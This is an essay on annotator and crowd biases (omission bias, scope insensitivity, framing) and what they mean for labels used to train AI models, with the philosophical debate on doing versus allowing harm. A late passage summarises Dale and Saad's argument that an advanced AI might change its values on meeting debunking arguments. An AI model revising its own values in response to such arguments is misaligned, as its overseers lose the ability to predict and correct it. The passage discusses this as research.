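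Because the pattern is regular, Kao and colleagues could run it backwards. Solving the first formula for J turns a median guess into a corrected estimate:

corrected estimate = e^((ln(median) − 0.68)/0.87)

If the median guess for a new jar is 1,000, the corrected estimate is about 1,280. The researchers also devised a corrected mean and a third method that finds the number most likely to have produced the set of guesses. In simulations, each of the three beat each of five standard methods, including the mean, the median and a trimmed mean, in 58% to 78% of trials. The simulated guesses came from the fitted formulas, which favours the correction. When the researchers used the real guesses instead, the advantage was smaller, and the corrected mean beat only three of the five standard methods.

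The correction also required little data. About 200 real guesses about jars with known contents were enough for the new methods to outperform all the standard ones. It did not require finding the best guessers, which might not have worked anyway. In a further test, 231 of 602 participants ignored information about other people's supposed guesses, and they were no more accurate than the rest.

### A thousand questions

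Researchers chose football spreads and jars because people get them wrong, so these cases might be unusual. Simoiu and colleagues tested crowds more broadly, with 20 questions on each of 50 topics, including dog breeds, calories in food, the populations of countries and the results of future elections. About 1,700 people gave some 510,000 answers. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for multiple-choice questions.

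On average, the crowd's answer ranked at the 66th percentile of individual answers on numerical questions and the 60th on multiple-choice questions. On some questions the crowd beat more than 95% of individuals, while on others it ranked below the middle. Ties partly explain the low ranks, and they also hold down the crowd's rank on easy questions. If 90 of 100 people choose the right answer and so does the crowd, the crowd ties with those 90 and ranks at about the 55th percentile.

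The most popular choice was right on 72% of the multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would have scored 25%. It was wrong on the other 28%, even though over a hundred people on average had answered each question. Some of these errors may have been near-ties decided by chance, but others probably came from wrong answers that appealed to people more than the right one did.

The crowd did much better over a whole topic, ranking at about the 86th or 87th percentile, because individuals who did well on one question often did badly on the next, while the crowd was steadier. The gain was large for retail prices, where few people were consistently good, and smaller for the populations of countries, where some individuals regularly beat the crowd. This is encouraging for anyone who collects thousands of labels, although a crowd can outrank most individuals and still get many answers wrong.

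The researchers also varied what people saw before answering. When participants saw the crowd's current answer (the running median or the three most popular choices), accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 72% to 67%. On numerical questions, the crowd's average rank fell from 66 to 63, although its average percentage error also fell slightly. Seeing the three most recent answers, or three answers from the most confident people, did not significantly change the crowd's rank.

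The harm came mainly when the first three people happened to answer badly. Crowds that saw their own consensus did not recover from this, even though participants could see how few answers it was based on. Showing the consensus turned early errors that could have been pure noise into a shared bias. An annotation tool that shows the current majority label could have the same effect.

### Applying this to moral labels

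Comparing two forms of a question can expose a bias even when nobody knows the right answer. A developer could ask annotators whether opening the gate would have been worse than leaving it open, and separately ask them to rate the blame for each from 0 to 100. If most people said opening it was worse but rated the two equally, at least one form would be misleading. The football scores showed which form to trust, but there is no such result for the gate, and Kelly's experiments are a reason not to assume that the more numerical form is better. Even if both forms produced the same verdict, they could share the same bias.

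The jar correction is harder to transfer because it needs some cases with known answers. If a developer fitted the correction using the annotators' median rating as the known answer, it would leave that rating unchanged, however biased the median was.

The 28% error rate on multiple-choice questions also cannot serve as an estimate of the error rate on moral questions. Simoiu and colleagues chose questions with answer keys and avoided those that were too easy or that nobody could learn to answer. The topic closest to morality mixed business ethics with negotiation and interview skills.

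Fans and annotators also differ in what they would accept as a mistake. A fan who backs the favourite against an unfair spread wants to win the bet and would presumably admit that the choice was bad. An annotator who blames the neighbour less for leaving the gate open may have answered an easier question, such as whether he did anything, or may believe on reflection that acting is worse than failing to act. The football results suggest that a warning might not be enough even for the fans, since they knew the spreads were against favourites and kept picking them.

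## Experiments on how widely moral biases are shared

Psychologists have no known answers to check moral judgements against, so they test for bias by comparing people's judgements of two versions of a story that differ in one feature, such as whether someone acts. They measure how far judgements of the two versions differ and how many people lean the same way.

### The tennis player and the witness

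In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania a story about John, a club tennis player who faces the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the house dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John keeps quiet, although he knows that a warning would change Ivan's mind. Either way, John hopes Ivan will be ill, Ivan gets a stomach ache, and John wins.

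The students rated John's immorality in each ending on a 100-point scale. Thirty-seven of the 57 (65%) rated keeping quiet as less bad than recommending the dressing, and one did the reverse. In a second story, a woman who has seen a car accident tries to protect the guilty driver by either lying to the police or telling them nothing. Thirty-nine students (68%) rated silence as less bad, and none rated it as worse. Among students who made a distinction, the average gap was 27.6 points, but individual gaps ranged from 1 to 70.

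These were considered judgements, since Spranca and colleagues put the endings side by side, paid the students by the hour and asked them to write down their reasons. Most of those who judged John's silence more leniently said that he did less to cause the stomach ache and that this justified the difference. But the sample was only 57 people, so the 95% confidence interval around 65% runs from about 53% to 77%, and the majority might be narrow even among students at this university.

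### How large the average effect is

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 Americans from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Each participant read only one ending of each story and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before rating it. Participants still judged acts more harshly than omissions, by 0.45 standard deviations (d) for the tennis player and 0.47 for the witness. They also awarded more compensation to the victims of acts.

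Participants attributed slightly more regret to John when he kept quiet than when he spoke up. Jamison and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because earlier research on everyday misfortunes had found that people regret actions more than inactions.

Because separate groups read about the act and the omission, differences in inferred intention could also explain the main result. Participants rated the acts as more intentional than the omissions, by 0.28 standard deviations for John and 0.58 for the witness. Someone who reads that John recommended the dressing may infer a stronger wish to harm than someone who reads that he kept quiet, and worse intentions are a good reason for a harsher judgement. Spranca and colleagues had tried to rule out this explanation in a second experiment, in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it anyway. Of 36 students, 33 said John's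 intention was the same in both endings, and 10 of those 33 still judged the recommendation more immoral. Intention therefore can't explain the whole effect, but it may explain part of the gap in the replication.

*Omissions and byproducts across moral domains* (DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban, 2012) tested twelve offences, including some that involved sexuality, food, property and group loyalty. Participants rated the omission as less wrong than the action for all twelve.

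Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) combined 49 effects from 21 samples in a meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning studies with strong results were probably more likely to be published, so the true average may be smaller.

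A gap of 0.45 standard deviations is hard to see in individual labels. If we compare a randomly chosen person's rating of an act with another person's rating of the matching omission, the act gets the harsher rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Averaging makes the bias much easier to see. In the mean of a hundred independent labels, the random noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a bias of 0.45 is 4.5 times as large.

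The table repeats this calculation for both ends of the confidence interval. It assumes that people judge acts correctly and omissions too leniently, and uses b² + s²/n as the formula for the expected squared error of a mean.

| Bias, in standard deviations | Labels at which bias and noise contribute equally | Bias divided by the noise in a mean of 100 | Share of expected squared error due to bias, 100 labels |
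|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 51 | 1.4 | 66% |
| 0.45 | 5 | 4.5 | 95% |
| 0.77 | 2 | 7.7 | 98% |

The uncertainty about the average effect matters in practice because it changes how many labels are worth collecting. At the central estimate, bias already causes half the expected error with five labels per item, as many as HelpSteer3-Preference collected. At the low end, a developer could usefully collect fifty labels per item.

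### An average effect can come from a minority

An average gap of 0.45 standard deviations could arise if everyone were 0.45 standard deviations more lenient towards omissions, or if 30% of people were 1.5 standard deviations more lenient and the other 70% treated acts and omissions alike. In the first case everyone would say that acting was worse if asked, but in the second only 30% would. Jamison and colleagues' data can't show which case is closer to the truth, because no participant judged both endings of a story.

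The original experiment suggests that about two thirds of people share the bias, but the follow-up by Spranca and colleagues suggests that only a minority do. Of the 35 students who saw no difference in intention in at least one story, only 12 judged any of the acts more harshly. The follow-up differed in several ways, any of which could have reduced the effect. John was about to act in both endings, the students did not learn what happened next, and they were asked directly whether the two endings were equally immoral. The direct question may have been important, because it offers equality as an answer, whereas asking for two ratings may lead students to think the ratings should differ.

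In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) used a game with real money. In one version, 210 people from a laboratory pool at Monash University in Australia played in groups of five. One player could press a red button to gain 40 units of game money, which cost a second player 120. Two others could press a green button to restore the victim's money, and those who pressed it split a cost of 40. If the harm went ahead, a bystander could propose fines for the player who had pressed red, for those who had not pressed green, or for both. The fines took effect if the victim agreed, and the bystander and the victim had to pay to impose them. In the other version, the harm required two red presses and only one player's failure to press green.

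When everyone responsible for the harm could be punished, bystanders proposed fining both kinds of player in about 35% of rounds. In 11% to 15% of rounds they proposed fining only those who had acted, and in 5% only those who had failed to act. In the rest they proposed no fines. Afterwards, 51% of participants said it was fairer to punish the harmful act, 19% said it was fairer to punish the omission, and 30% found both equally fair. The act and the omission aren't perfectly matched, because a player who presses red starts the harm for profit, while one who doesn't press green declines to pay for someone else's damage, and some participants may have had that difference in mind.

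Spranca and colleagues also gave students a story about a mechanic who can switch a runaway train between two tracks, with two men working on one and three on the other. The table includes the share who thought it worse to send the train towards the three than to let it roll towards them.

| Experiment | Act worse | No consistent difference | Omission worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spranca and colleagues: tennis player | 65% | 33% | 2% |
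| The same: witness | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| The same: tennis player about to act | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| The same: witness about to act | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| The same: train heading for three men | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Handfield and colleagues: fairness of punishment | 51% | 30% | 19% |

Most people show omission bias with some stories and questions but not with others. The opposite bias is rare in the student experiments and less common than omission bias in the game, so there is little to cancel omission bias in an average. Even a minority can then shift the mean, so the argument about averages doesn't require most people to share the bias.

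Averages can also make a divided population look united. In a second experiment, Handfield and colleagues had 138 people play in 23 groups of six, with two red buttons and two green ones. In all 23 groups, the average proposed fine was higher for acts than for omissions. Yet bystanders proposed to punish only the actors in 28% of the relevant rounds, and both actors and omitters in 33%.

### When one option does more harm

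The harm is the same in both endings of the tennis story, but annotators who compare two plans often have to weigh an omission against an act that does less harm. Spranca and colleagues tested this with a medical case in which an infection had a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage and the treatment had a 15% chance. In other versions, they swapped the two risks. Forty-eight students each rated treating and doing nothing on a scale of −100 to 100 from the perspectives of a doctor, a patient and a public health official.

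The students rated doing nothing higher in 13% of comparisons where treatment was safer, and rated treatment higher in 2% of comparisons where doing nothing was safer. Ratings of doing nothing were 16 points higher on average, but this was usually not enough to put the more dangerous option first. A dataset that recorded only the preferred option would contain relatively few of these errors, while a dataset of ratings would contain the whole 16-point shift.

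Bartels (2008) similarly found that when participants evaluated two choices together, the total harm influenced their approval, but the distinction between doing and allowing harm did not. So in preference pairs, omission bias is probably most damaging when the two options lead to about the same amount of harm, as in the question about the neighbour and the gate.

### Evidence from other populations

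Most of the participants in these experiments were American students or American internet users, and the players at Monash were also mostly young. Abarbanell and Hauser (2010), in *Mayan Morality*, gave translated dilemmas to rural speakers of Tseltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. These participants did not judge harmful acts as worse than harmful omissions, although a more educated and less rural Mayan comparison group did. The rural participants understood the dilemmas and agreed that acts play a larger causal role than omissions, so neither misunderstanding nor a different view of causation explains the difference.

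Results from one small rural population are enough to show that omission bias isn't universal and that it may depend partly on schooling or on life in large societies, though they can't establish how the bias varies around the world. Annotators usually have schooling and live in large societies, so a developer who hired in ten countries might still get educated city-dwellers with the same bias.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

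The best-known evidence for scope insensitivity comes from the dispute over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. Everyone involved expected the government to claim damages using contingent valuation, a method in which researchers ask people how much they would pay for something that has no market price. Exxon hired economists to examine the method. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked three separate groups what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory waterfowl. The groups gave "essentially the same answer". A second survey, which compared a programme against small oil spills with one against all spills, produced a similar result.

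Exxon had an interest in this finding, because insensitive answers would discredit surveys that could cost it a great deal of money. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, writes that the company did not pressure them. William Desvousges recalls that the team was responding to a request for proposals in which Exxon listed topics of interest. But he also recalls that he expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

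The economist Peter Diamond and colleagues also found no significant difference in what people would pay to protect each of three wilderness areas in the western United States. This is weaker evidence, since the areas ranged only from 0.7 to 1.3 million acres, and a twofold difference is easier to overlook than a hundredfold one.

Other tests have found that people do offer more money for a larger amount. In his review *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Richard Carson answers critics who thought that few independent tests existed by listing more than 30 that asked separate groups to value different amounts. Most of them found this effect. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) reports a mixed result. Separate groups offered significantly more to protect a larger set of American species than to protect part of it, but people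 who valued both did not. This surprised the researchers, because a person who sees both questions can easily notice that one covers more species.

A survey passes this kind of test if people offer more for the larger good and the difference is statistically significant, even if it is tiny. Suppose one group would pay $20 to save 2,000 birds and another $25 to save 200,000. With enough participants the survey would pass, although the payment per bird fell by almost 99%. So the successful tests rule out complete insensitivity, but people may still severely underweight large numbers.

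A failed test isn't conclusive either. A reader of *Scope insensitivity*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, pointed out in a comment that someone who would pay $100 to save 10 swans can't pay $1,000,000 to save 100,000. Boyle objects instead that each person in the bird survey saw only one number, whereas shoppers can compare their options. Without a comparison, people may struggle to tell whether 20,000 birds is a lot. Boyle cites research in which people who chose between different levels of a good were more sensitive to scope, though such choices may also exaggerate what people would really pay.

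The main limitation of these studies for machine learning is that they measure payments, while annotators usually rate or compare answers. The bird survey also asked a separate group about each number, so it can't show what share of people would value all three equally.

### Identifiable victims

People supposedly also help a single named victim more readily than a large anonymous group. In 2007, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave more after reading about one hungry child than after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated this work with about a thousand participants and found no such difference.

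This one failed replication of a well-known effect removes the justification for treating it as a bias that most annotators bring to their work, though the effect may still occur with other charities, stories or donors. By contrast, the tennis story result, which also concerns sympathy for victims, held up in a similar replication by some of the same researchers' colleagues.

### Framing

Framing effects concern only how someone describes a story, unlike omission bias and scope insensitivity, which concern what happens in it. In the most famous example of framing, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of people chose the certain option. Another version describes the same outcomes in terms of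 deaths. The certain option means that 400 people will die, and the gamble offers a one-third chance that nobody will. Only 22% chose the certain option in this version.

If the two groups are alike, the wording would lead between 50% and 72% of people to choose the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. The figure is at least 50% because the share choosing the certain option fell from 72% to 22%, and at most 72% because no more than that chose it in the first version.

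The disease problem produces an unusually strong framing effect. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments covering 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each version to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. But small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing, and many results barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical results to stand in for the missing studies, the estimate fell to 0.22, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.28.

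By a standard conversion, an effect of 0.22 corresponds to a gap of about ten percentage points, such as 55% choosing an option in one version and 45% in the other. That gap could arise if framing changed the choices of only a tenth of the population. McDonald and colleagues say it is still unclear whether framing moves everyone a little or a few people a lot, because most experiments show each participant only one version. They found no significant difference between students and other people, or between online and laboratory studies. But the underlying effects varied widely between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 0.32 around the uncorrected average of 0.50, so framing may have no effect or the opposite effect in a small share of settings.

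Framing can still bias a whole dataset if all the questions are worded the same way. But the direction of the bias depends on the wording, so it can differ between questions if different people write them.

### Whether participants accept the story as written

All these experiments assume that participants judge the story the researchers wrote. This assumption can fail badly, as a dispute over a method for analysing moral dilemmas shows. In 2017, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model, which estimates how much people's answers depend on consequences, on moral norms and on a general preference for inaction. To separate these three influences, they wrote four versions of each dilemma, varying whether a norm forbids or requires an action and whether the action has better or worse consequences than doing nothing.

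One dilemma concerns a hospital director and a student with a contagious virus. In one version, the virus is deadly to children and elderly people, and the only drug that can stop it from spreading will kill the student. The norm forbids giving the drug, but the consequences favour it. In another version, the virus only causes stomach cramps, and the student will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus. Both the norm and the consequences are supposed to favour sending her home.

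When the better outcome and a moral rule both favour the same option, choosing the other one looks perverse. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, noticed that participants in one of Gawronski's studies did this about 30% of the time, and suspected that many had understood the dilemmas differently from the researchers. They gave two of the dilemmas to 100 people, mostly Americans, and asked them which option had the better outcome and which one a moral rule favoured. Between 26% and 40% of the answers were perverse by the researchers' classification, but only 4% to 9% were by the participants' own. Some participants had added options, such as quarantining a student or flying in specialists. Others had probably read too quickly, since people who answered faster gave more perverse answers.

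Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, replied that the model describes patterns in people's answers, not their conscious thoughts, so participants need only respond as though they accepted the intended norms. They reported that the model fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies. But they found that one of the six dilemmas did not work as intended and recommended dropping it. Dropping it changed the statistical significance of only one of 24 comparisons.

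In a rejoinder under the same main title, Baron and Goodwin (2021) argued that a good fit is a weak test, because a minority who read a dilemma differently can distort the results even if the majority read it as intended. Their numerical example shows how. The model's estimate of sensitivity to consequences is

C = (W − X + Y − Z) / 2

W and X are the shares of people who choose to act when a norm forbids it, W when acting has better consequences and X when it has worse ones. Y and Z are the corresponding shares when a norm requires action. If W, X, Y and Z are 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, C is 0.4. Now suppose the benefits of acting are ambiguous, so that W and Y each fall by 0.2. C falls to 0.2 because people read the scenarios differently, even though they care about consequences as much as before.

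Baron and Goodwin make the stronger argument on this point, at least for anyone who wants to know what individual people value. Gawronski and colleagues are right that a model can describe answers without explaining them, but a developer who trains a model on moral judgements needs to know what the annotators were judging.

Both sides' data also count against a universal preference for inaction. On the CNI model's scale, 0.5 means no preference and higher values favour inaction. In two of Gawronski's studies, men scored 0.48 and 0.46, and women scored 0.56 and 0.53. Wording made a larger difference, with scores of 0.48 and 0.44 when the questions asked for a moral judgement, and 0.61 and 0.58 when they asked about moral action. In Baron and Goodwin's two experiments, the average leaned slightly towards inaction in the first, though not significantly, and slightly towards action in the second.

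Omission bias seems to be a reluctance to cause harm directly. Baron and Goodwin describe earlier research in which people opposed a vaccine that would kill some children but save more. Much of the opposition disappeared when the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. Vaccinating was an action in both versions, and the numbers were the same, so a more general dislike of acting can't explain the change.

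The tennis story is less likely to be misread than the hospital dilemmas, because the outcome is the same in both endings and Jamison and colleagues checked that participants had understood it. Their participants still disagreed about how much John had intended. Annotators may also disagree about what an omission is. Baron and Goodwin asked their first group which option was an omission. The correct answer was always the option that began with "Do nothing", but participants identified it only 37% of the time and were unsure 49% of the time, partly because some regarded doing nothing as a choice like any other. An annotator who thinks this way might say that the neighbour did something when he walked past the open gate.

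## Whether a shared moral pattern is an error

Most of the students who judged John's silence more leniently than his recommendation could explain why. But whether they were mistaken depends on the standard of correct judgement. Moral philosophers disagree about that standard, and many would side with the students.

### The case that omission bias is a mistake

The psychologist Jonathan Baron, who helped run the tennis experiment, is a consequentialist, meaning he judges decisions by their expected consequences. In *Nonconsequentialist decisions* (1994), he counts consequences as good if they help people achieve their goals. He asks which rules people have reason to want others to follow, rather than appealing to intuitions about cases, because the dispute is about whether to trust those intuitions. Suppose one rule forbids only harmful acts, while a broader rule also requires people to help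 whenever not helping would do more harm than helping, counting the helper's effort as a harm. Anyone who may someday need help is better off if others follow the broader rule. Baron concludes that people have no general reason to promote a rule that treats acts differently from failures to act.

In his main example, a girl has a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease, and a vaccine would prevent the disease but has a 5 in 10,000 chance of killing her. She would want whoever decides for her to choose the vaccine. In an experiment by Ritov and Baron, people imagined that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in 10,000 children and stated the highest death rate from a vaccine that they would accept for their own child. Most answered well below 9 in 10,000, and those who showed this reluctance accepted about 5 on average. A parent who refuses a vaccine with a risk of 6 in 10,000 leaves the child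 more likely to die.

Baron thinks people overgeneralise a useful rule. Harmful acts are usually more intentional than harmful omissions, so condemning acts more strongly gives sensible results most of the time. But people still do this when the intentions are the same. He compares them to pupils who learn that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height and then apply the formula to other shapes that look similar. Moral rules are harder to correct than formulas because people become committed to them.

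*Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (Singer, 2005) responds to the frequent objection that utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total well-being, conflicts with common moral intuitions. Singer argues that this objection loses its force once we understand how much those intuitions owe to heuristics, or mental shortcuts. Elsewhere he has argued that people recoil from pushing a stranger into the path of a runaway trolley, but not from killing someone by diverting it with a switch, because our ancestors' violence was hand to hand. He thinks this history has no moral importance.

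Baron acknowledges one exception to his argument. If people particularly dislike being harmed by acts, for reasons that don't come from their moral beliefs, then a rule that singles out acts would help them achieve their goals. For example, some patients might want doctors to withhold treatment in certain conditions but not to kill them. Baron doubts that people generally have such a desire.

### The case for a real moral difference

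Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh survey the opposing view in *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025). Much of the debate began with a pair of cases by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels expects readers to agree that Smith is no worse than Jones, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

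Frances Kamm, a leading defender of the distinction, doubts that people see the two men as equals. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the child back to life. Shelly Kagan is a critic of the distinction, but he questions the step from one pair of cases to a general rule. Rachels assumes that a morally relevant factor always adds the same amount to the total, but factors could combine in other ways. If they multiply, for instance, a factor can matter a great deal in one case and not at all in another.

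Warren Quinn replies that harming someone is harder to justify than allowing the same harm, but that the two can be equally bad when neither is justified. He compares this to the right to keep people out of one's home. The police can override that right more easily than a private citizen can, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a private one. The neighbour had no justification for leaving the gate open, so Quinn could accept answer A, which blames him about as much as if he had opened it. Annotators who take off 20 points for the omission may therefore be wrong even if the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters morally.

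Quinn argues that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters because people's bodies belong to them. If others could rightly kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't show why rights against harm should take priority over other rights. Woollard tries to fill this gap by arguing that for people's bodies and belongings to be really theirs, they need protection both from harmful intrusion and from constant demands to use what they own for others' benefit. She concludes that morality must restrict doing harm and sometimes permit allowing it. The permission seems weakest where helping requires almost no sacrifice, as it would have at the gate.

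Other cases suggest that people would lose something they value if a developer removed the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Kamm imagines a trolley heading towards five people, which a bystander could divert towards a different five. If doing and allowing harm were morally the same, the bystander could choose either, since five people would die each way. Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must not divert the trolley. A model that had learned to judge actions only by the number of deaths would rate diverting it as acceptable.

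Kamm doesn't treat intuitions as final either. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim*, an essay on LessWrong, cites her among the philosophers who think that a principle must be attractive in itself as well as fit people's judgements about cases. Agreement among a large majority of annotators would not settle, for her or for Baron, whether a shared moral pattern is an error.

### Tests that assume no moral theory

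We might recognise some signs of error without first deciding between Baron and Kamm. A judgement looks mistaken if it changes when someone describes the same case differently, if people abandon it after comparing the two descriptions, or if its cause is morally irrelevant. Some of the three patterns show these signs more than others.

| Sign of error | Framing effects | Scope insensitivity | Omission bias |
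|---|---|---|---|
| The judgement changes with the description | Yes, by definition | Yes, if a large total is divided into parts | Mainly in borderline cases |
| People abandon it when they compare versions | Not always | Sometimes | Many do not, but an argument can change their minds |
| Its cause is morally irrelevant | Usually | Probably | Disputed |

The case for calling a shared moral pattern an error is strongest for framing effects. In the disease problem, the share of people who chose the certain option fell from 72% to 22% when only the wording changed. Anyone whose choice would change with the wording is wrong at least once, whatever morality requires. But the test doesn't show which answer is wrong, and the average of the two percentages, 47%, is not an estimate of the right answer.

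Even here, we need some theory to decide that two descriptions are of the same case. Baron reports that when the psychologist Deborah Frisch asked participants whether they considered such pairs of situations equivalent, they often did not. He also mentions the philosopher Frederic Schick, who thinks that how people understand a situation can properly affect what they should choose. Wording can also help the listener. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, suggest that a doctor might present a treatment positively or negatively in light of the alternatives, which gives the patient a point of reference. That argument is a weak defence of annotators who already have all the relevant numbers.

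Scope insensitivity can also produce a contradiction. Suppose someone would pay $20 to save 2,000 birds and $20 to save 200,000. The larger group is equal to a hundred flocks of 2,000, so unless a limited budget explains the payments, this person values each flock at $20 on its own but all hundred together at only $20. Comparing amounts reduces the insensitivity in some studies but not in others. The likely cause is that a number is hard to judge when seen alone, and this difficulty is unrelated to the value of the birds.

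Neither side in the debate about doing and allowing harm defends complete insensitivity to numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as normal the view that someone who must either harm one person or harm five should harm one, and that the same holds for allowing harm. Milder insensitivity can be reasonable. The last 2,000 birds of a species may matter more than the next 2,000, because they keep the species alive.

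Omission bias is harder to classify as an error than judging a single event differently when its description changes, because opening a gate and leaving it open are different events. But wording might still explain the intuition that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory*, argues that wording explains the intuition in one thought experiment that philosophers have used to support the distinction. She relies on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a baseline and give losses more weight. Killing people takes away something they have, while failing to save them may seem only to deny them a gain. If so, the intuition may depend on the choice of baseline, which a different description can change.

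Kamm answers with a case in which everyone faces a loss. A driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom before poisonous snakes reach the town, and can arrive in time only by running over a healthy person who is blocking the road. Running that person over still seems wrong, although the five will also lose their lives if the driver is late. *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999) objects that Horowitz misunderstands how people use reflection to assess their first intuitions. Colombo, another philosopher, argues that framing may affect borderline cases but that intuitions about ordinary ones can still be trustworthy. The gate is closer to an ordinary case, while a doctor who unplugs one patient's respirator to save five others is closer to the border.

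Moral judgement may also influence what people count as an omission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cushman and colleagues found in 2008 that people's moral appraisals affected whether they classified behaviour as doing or allowing. An annotator who despises the neighbour may be more willing to say that the neighbour killed the dog rather than let it die. The classification is then partly a result of the blame, so it can't fully explain it.

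Many people keep the distinction after comparing the two versions. Baron concedes that participants show omission bias knowingly and can give reasons for it, so he needs a moral theory to call it an error. Similarly, in a study of political reforms, only 39% of participants would vote for a 100% tax on petrol, yet 48% of opponents thought it would do more good than harm overall. Among the opponents who thought this, 75% gave the harm to some people as a reason for their vote.

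However, omission bias largely disappeared when Baron presented participants with a Golden Rule argument, which asks people to choose as they would want others to choose for them. This is the best evidence that the pattern might not survive reflection. But in the vaccination case, the same child faces both risks and would want the smaller one. Quinn could also favour the vaccine, because his right against harm makes an exception for people who wish to undergo it. The result does not show that people would drop the distinction between acts and omissions when an act harms one person to protect another.

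It is also hard to tell whether the cause of omission bias is a mistake. Spranca and colleagues found that people who judged omissions more leniently tended to believe that omissions do not cause outcomes. That belief is false on a common account of causation, in which a gardener who fails to water the plants causes their death because they would otherwise have lived. But people may have a narrower kind of causation in mind, and philosophers dispute whether that kind matters morally. Similarly, Baron's explanation makes omission bias a mistake only if intentions and consequences matter morally and the difference between doing and allowing harm does not.

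Philosophers may have derived their principles from the same intuitions that everyone else has. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that people often judge in line with philosophical principles without knowing them, and that some of these patterns appear by early childhood. They conclude that moral principles get their content from moral judgements, rather than the reverse. If they are right, agreement between philosophers and annotators is weaker evidence than it looks, just as agreement between voters is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated.

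### Evolutionary debunking

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that discredit values by explaining how they evolved. It illustrates the idea with someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that a pill caused the belief. The trees may still be native to Australia, but the person no longer has a good reason to think so. According to debunking arguments, natural selection acts like the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

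If evolution discredits every moral value, it discredits concern for consequences along with omission bias, and a developer has no values left to teach. A critic of omission bias therefore has to explain why evolution made people wrong about omissions but not about suffering. Some philosophers have tried to make this kind of distinction. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence, and Joshua Greene argues that values based on duties are less justified than consequentialist ones. Dale and Saad describe the standing of debunking arguments as extremely controversial.

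Dale and Saad nevertheless think AI developers must prepare for debunking arguments, because an advanced system could encounter one and change its values. Ordinary RLHF probably wouldn't prepare it well. Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to base a high-stakes decision on how a typical adult without relevant training would respond to such an argument, and experts disagree about the right response. They recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little, because a mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct one would not be enough to make a dangerous system safe.

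Dale and Saad tentatively propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, such as a utilitarian, a believer in duties and a defender of common sense. The parliament could act only with a high level of agreement. In a test they propose, three members would vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would prevent it. The proposal favours inaction, which someone who shares Baron's view might find suspicious. But Dale and Saad defend this on consequentialist grounds, arguing that people can usually later correct a failure to act, whereas a catastrophic action may be irreversible. They acknowledge that this reasoning fails in situations such as combat or motorway driving, where waiting can be as dangerous as acting.

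### If there is no moral fact to estimate

The formula for the error of an average assumes that there is a right answer. If moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, the mean label is an estimate of one of them. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that labelling tasks sometimes have no single true answer, because reasonable people can understand a question fully and still disagree. They also point out that people have averaged opinions democratically for thousands of years, for instance by majority vote. If annotation is a vote, we should judge the result by whether the procedure was fair, and a bias shared by all the voters counts as their view rather than as an error.

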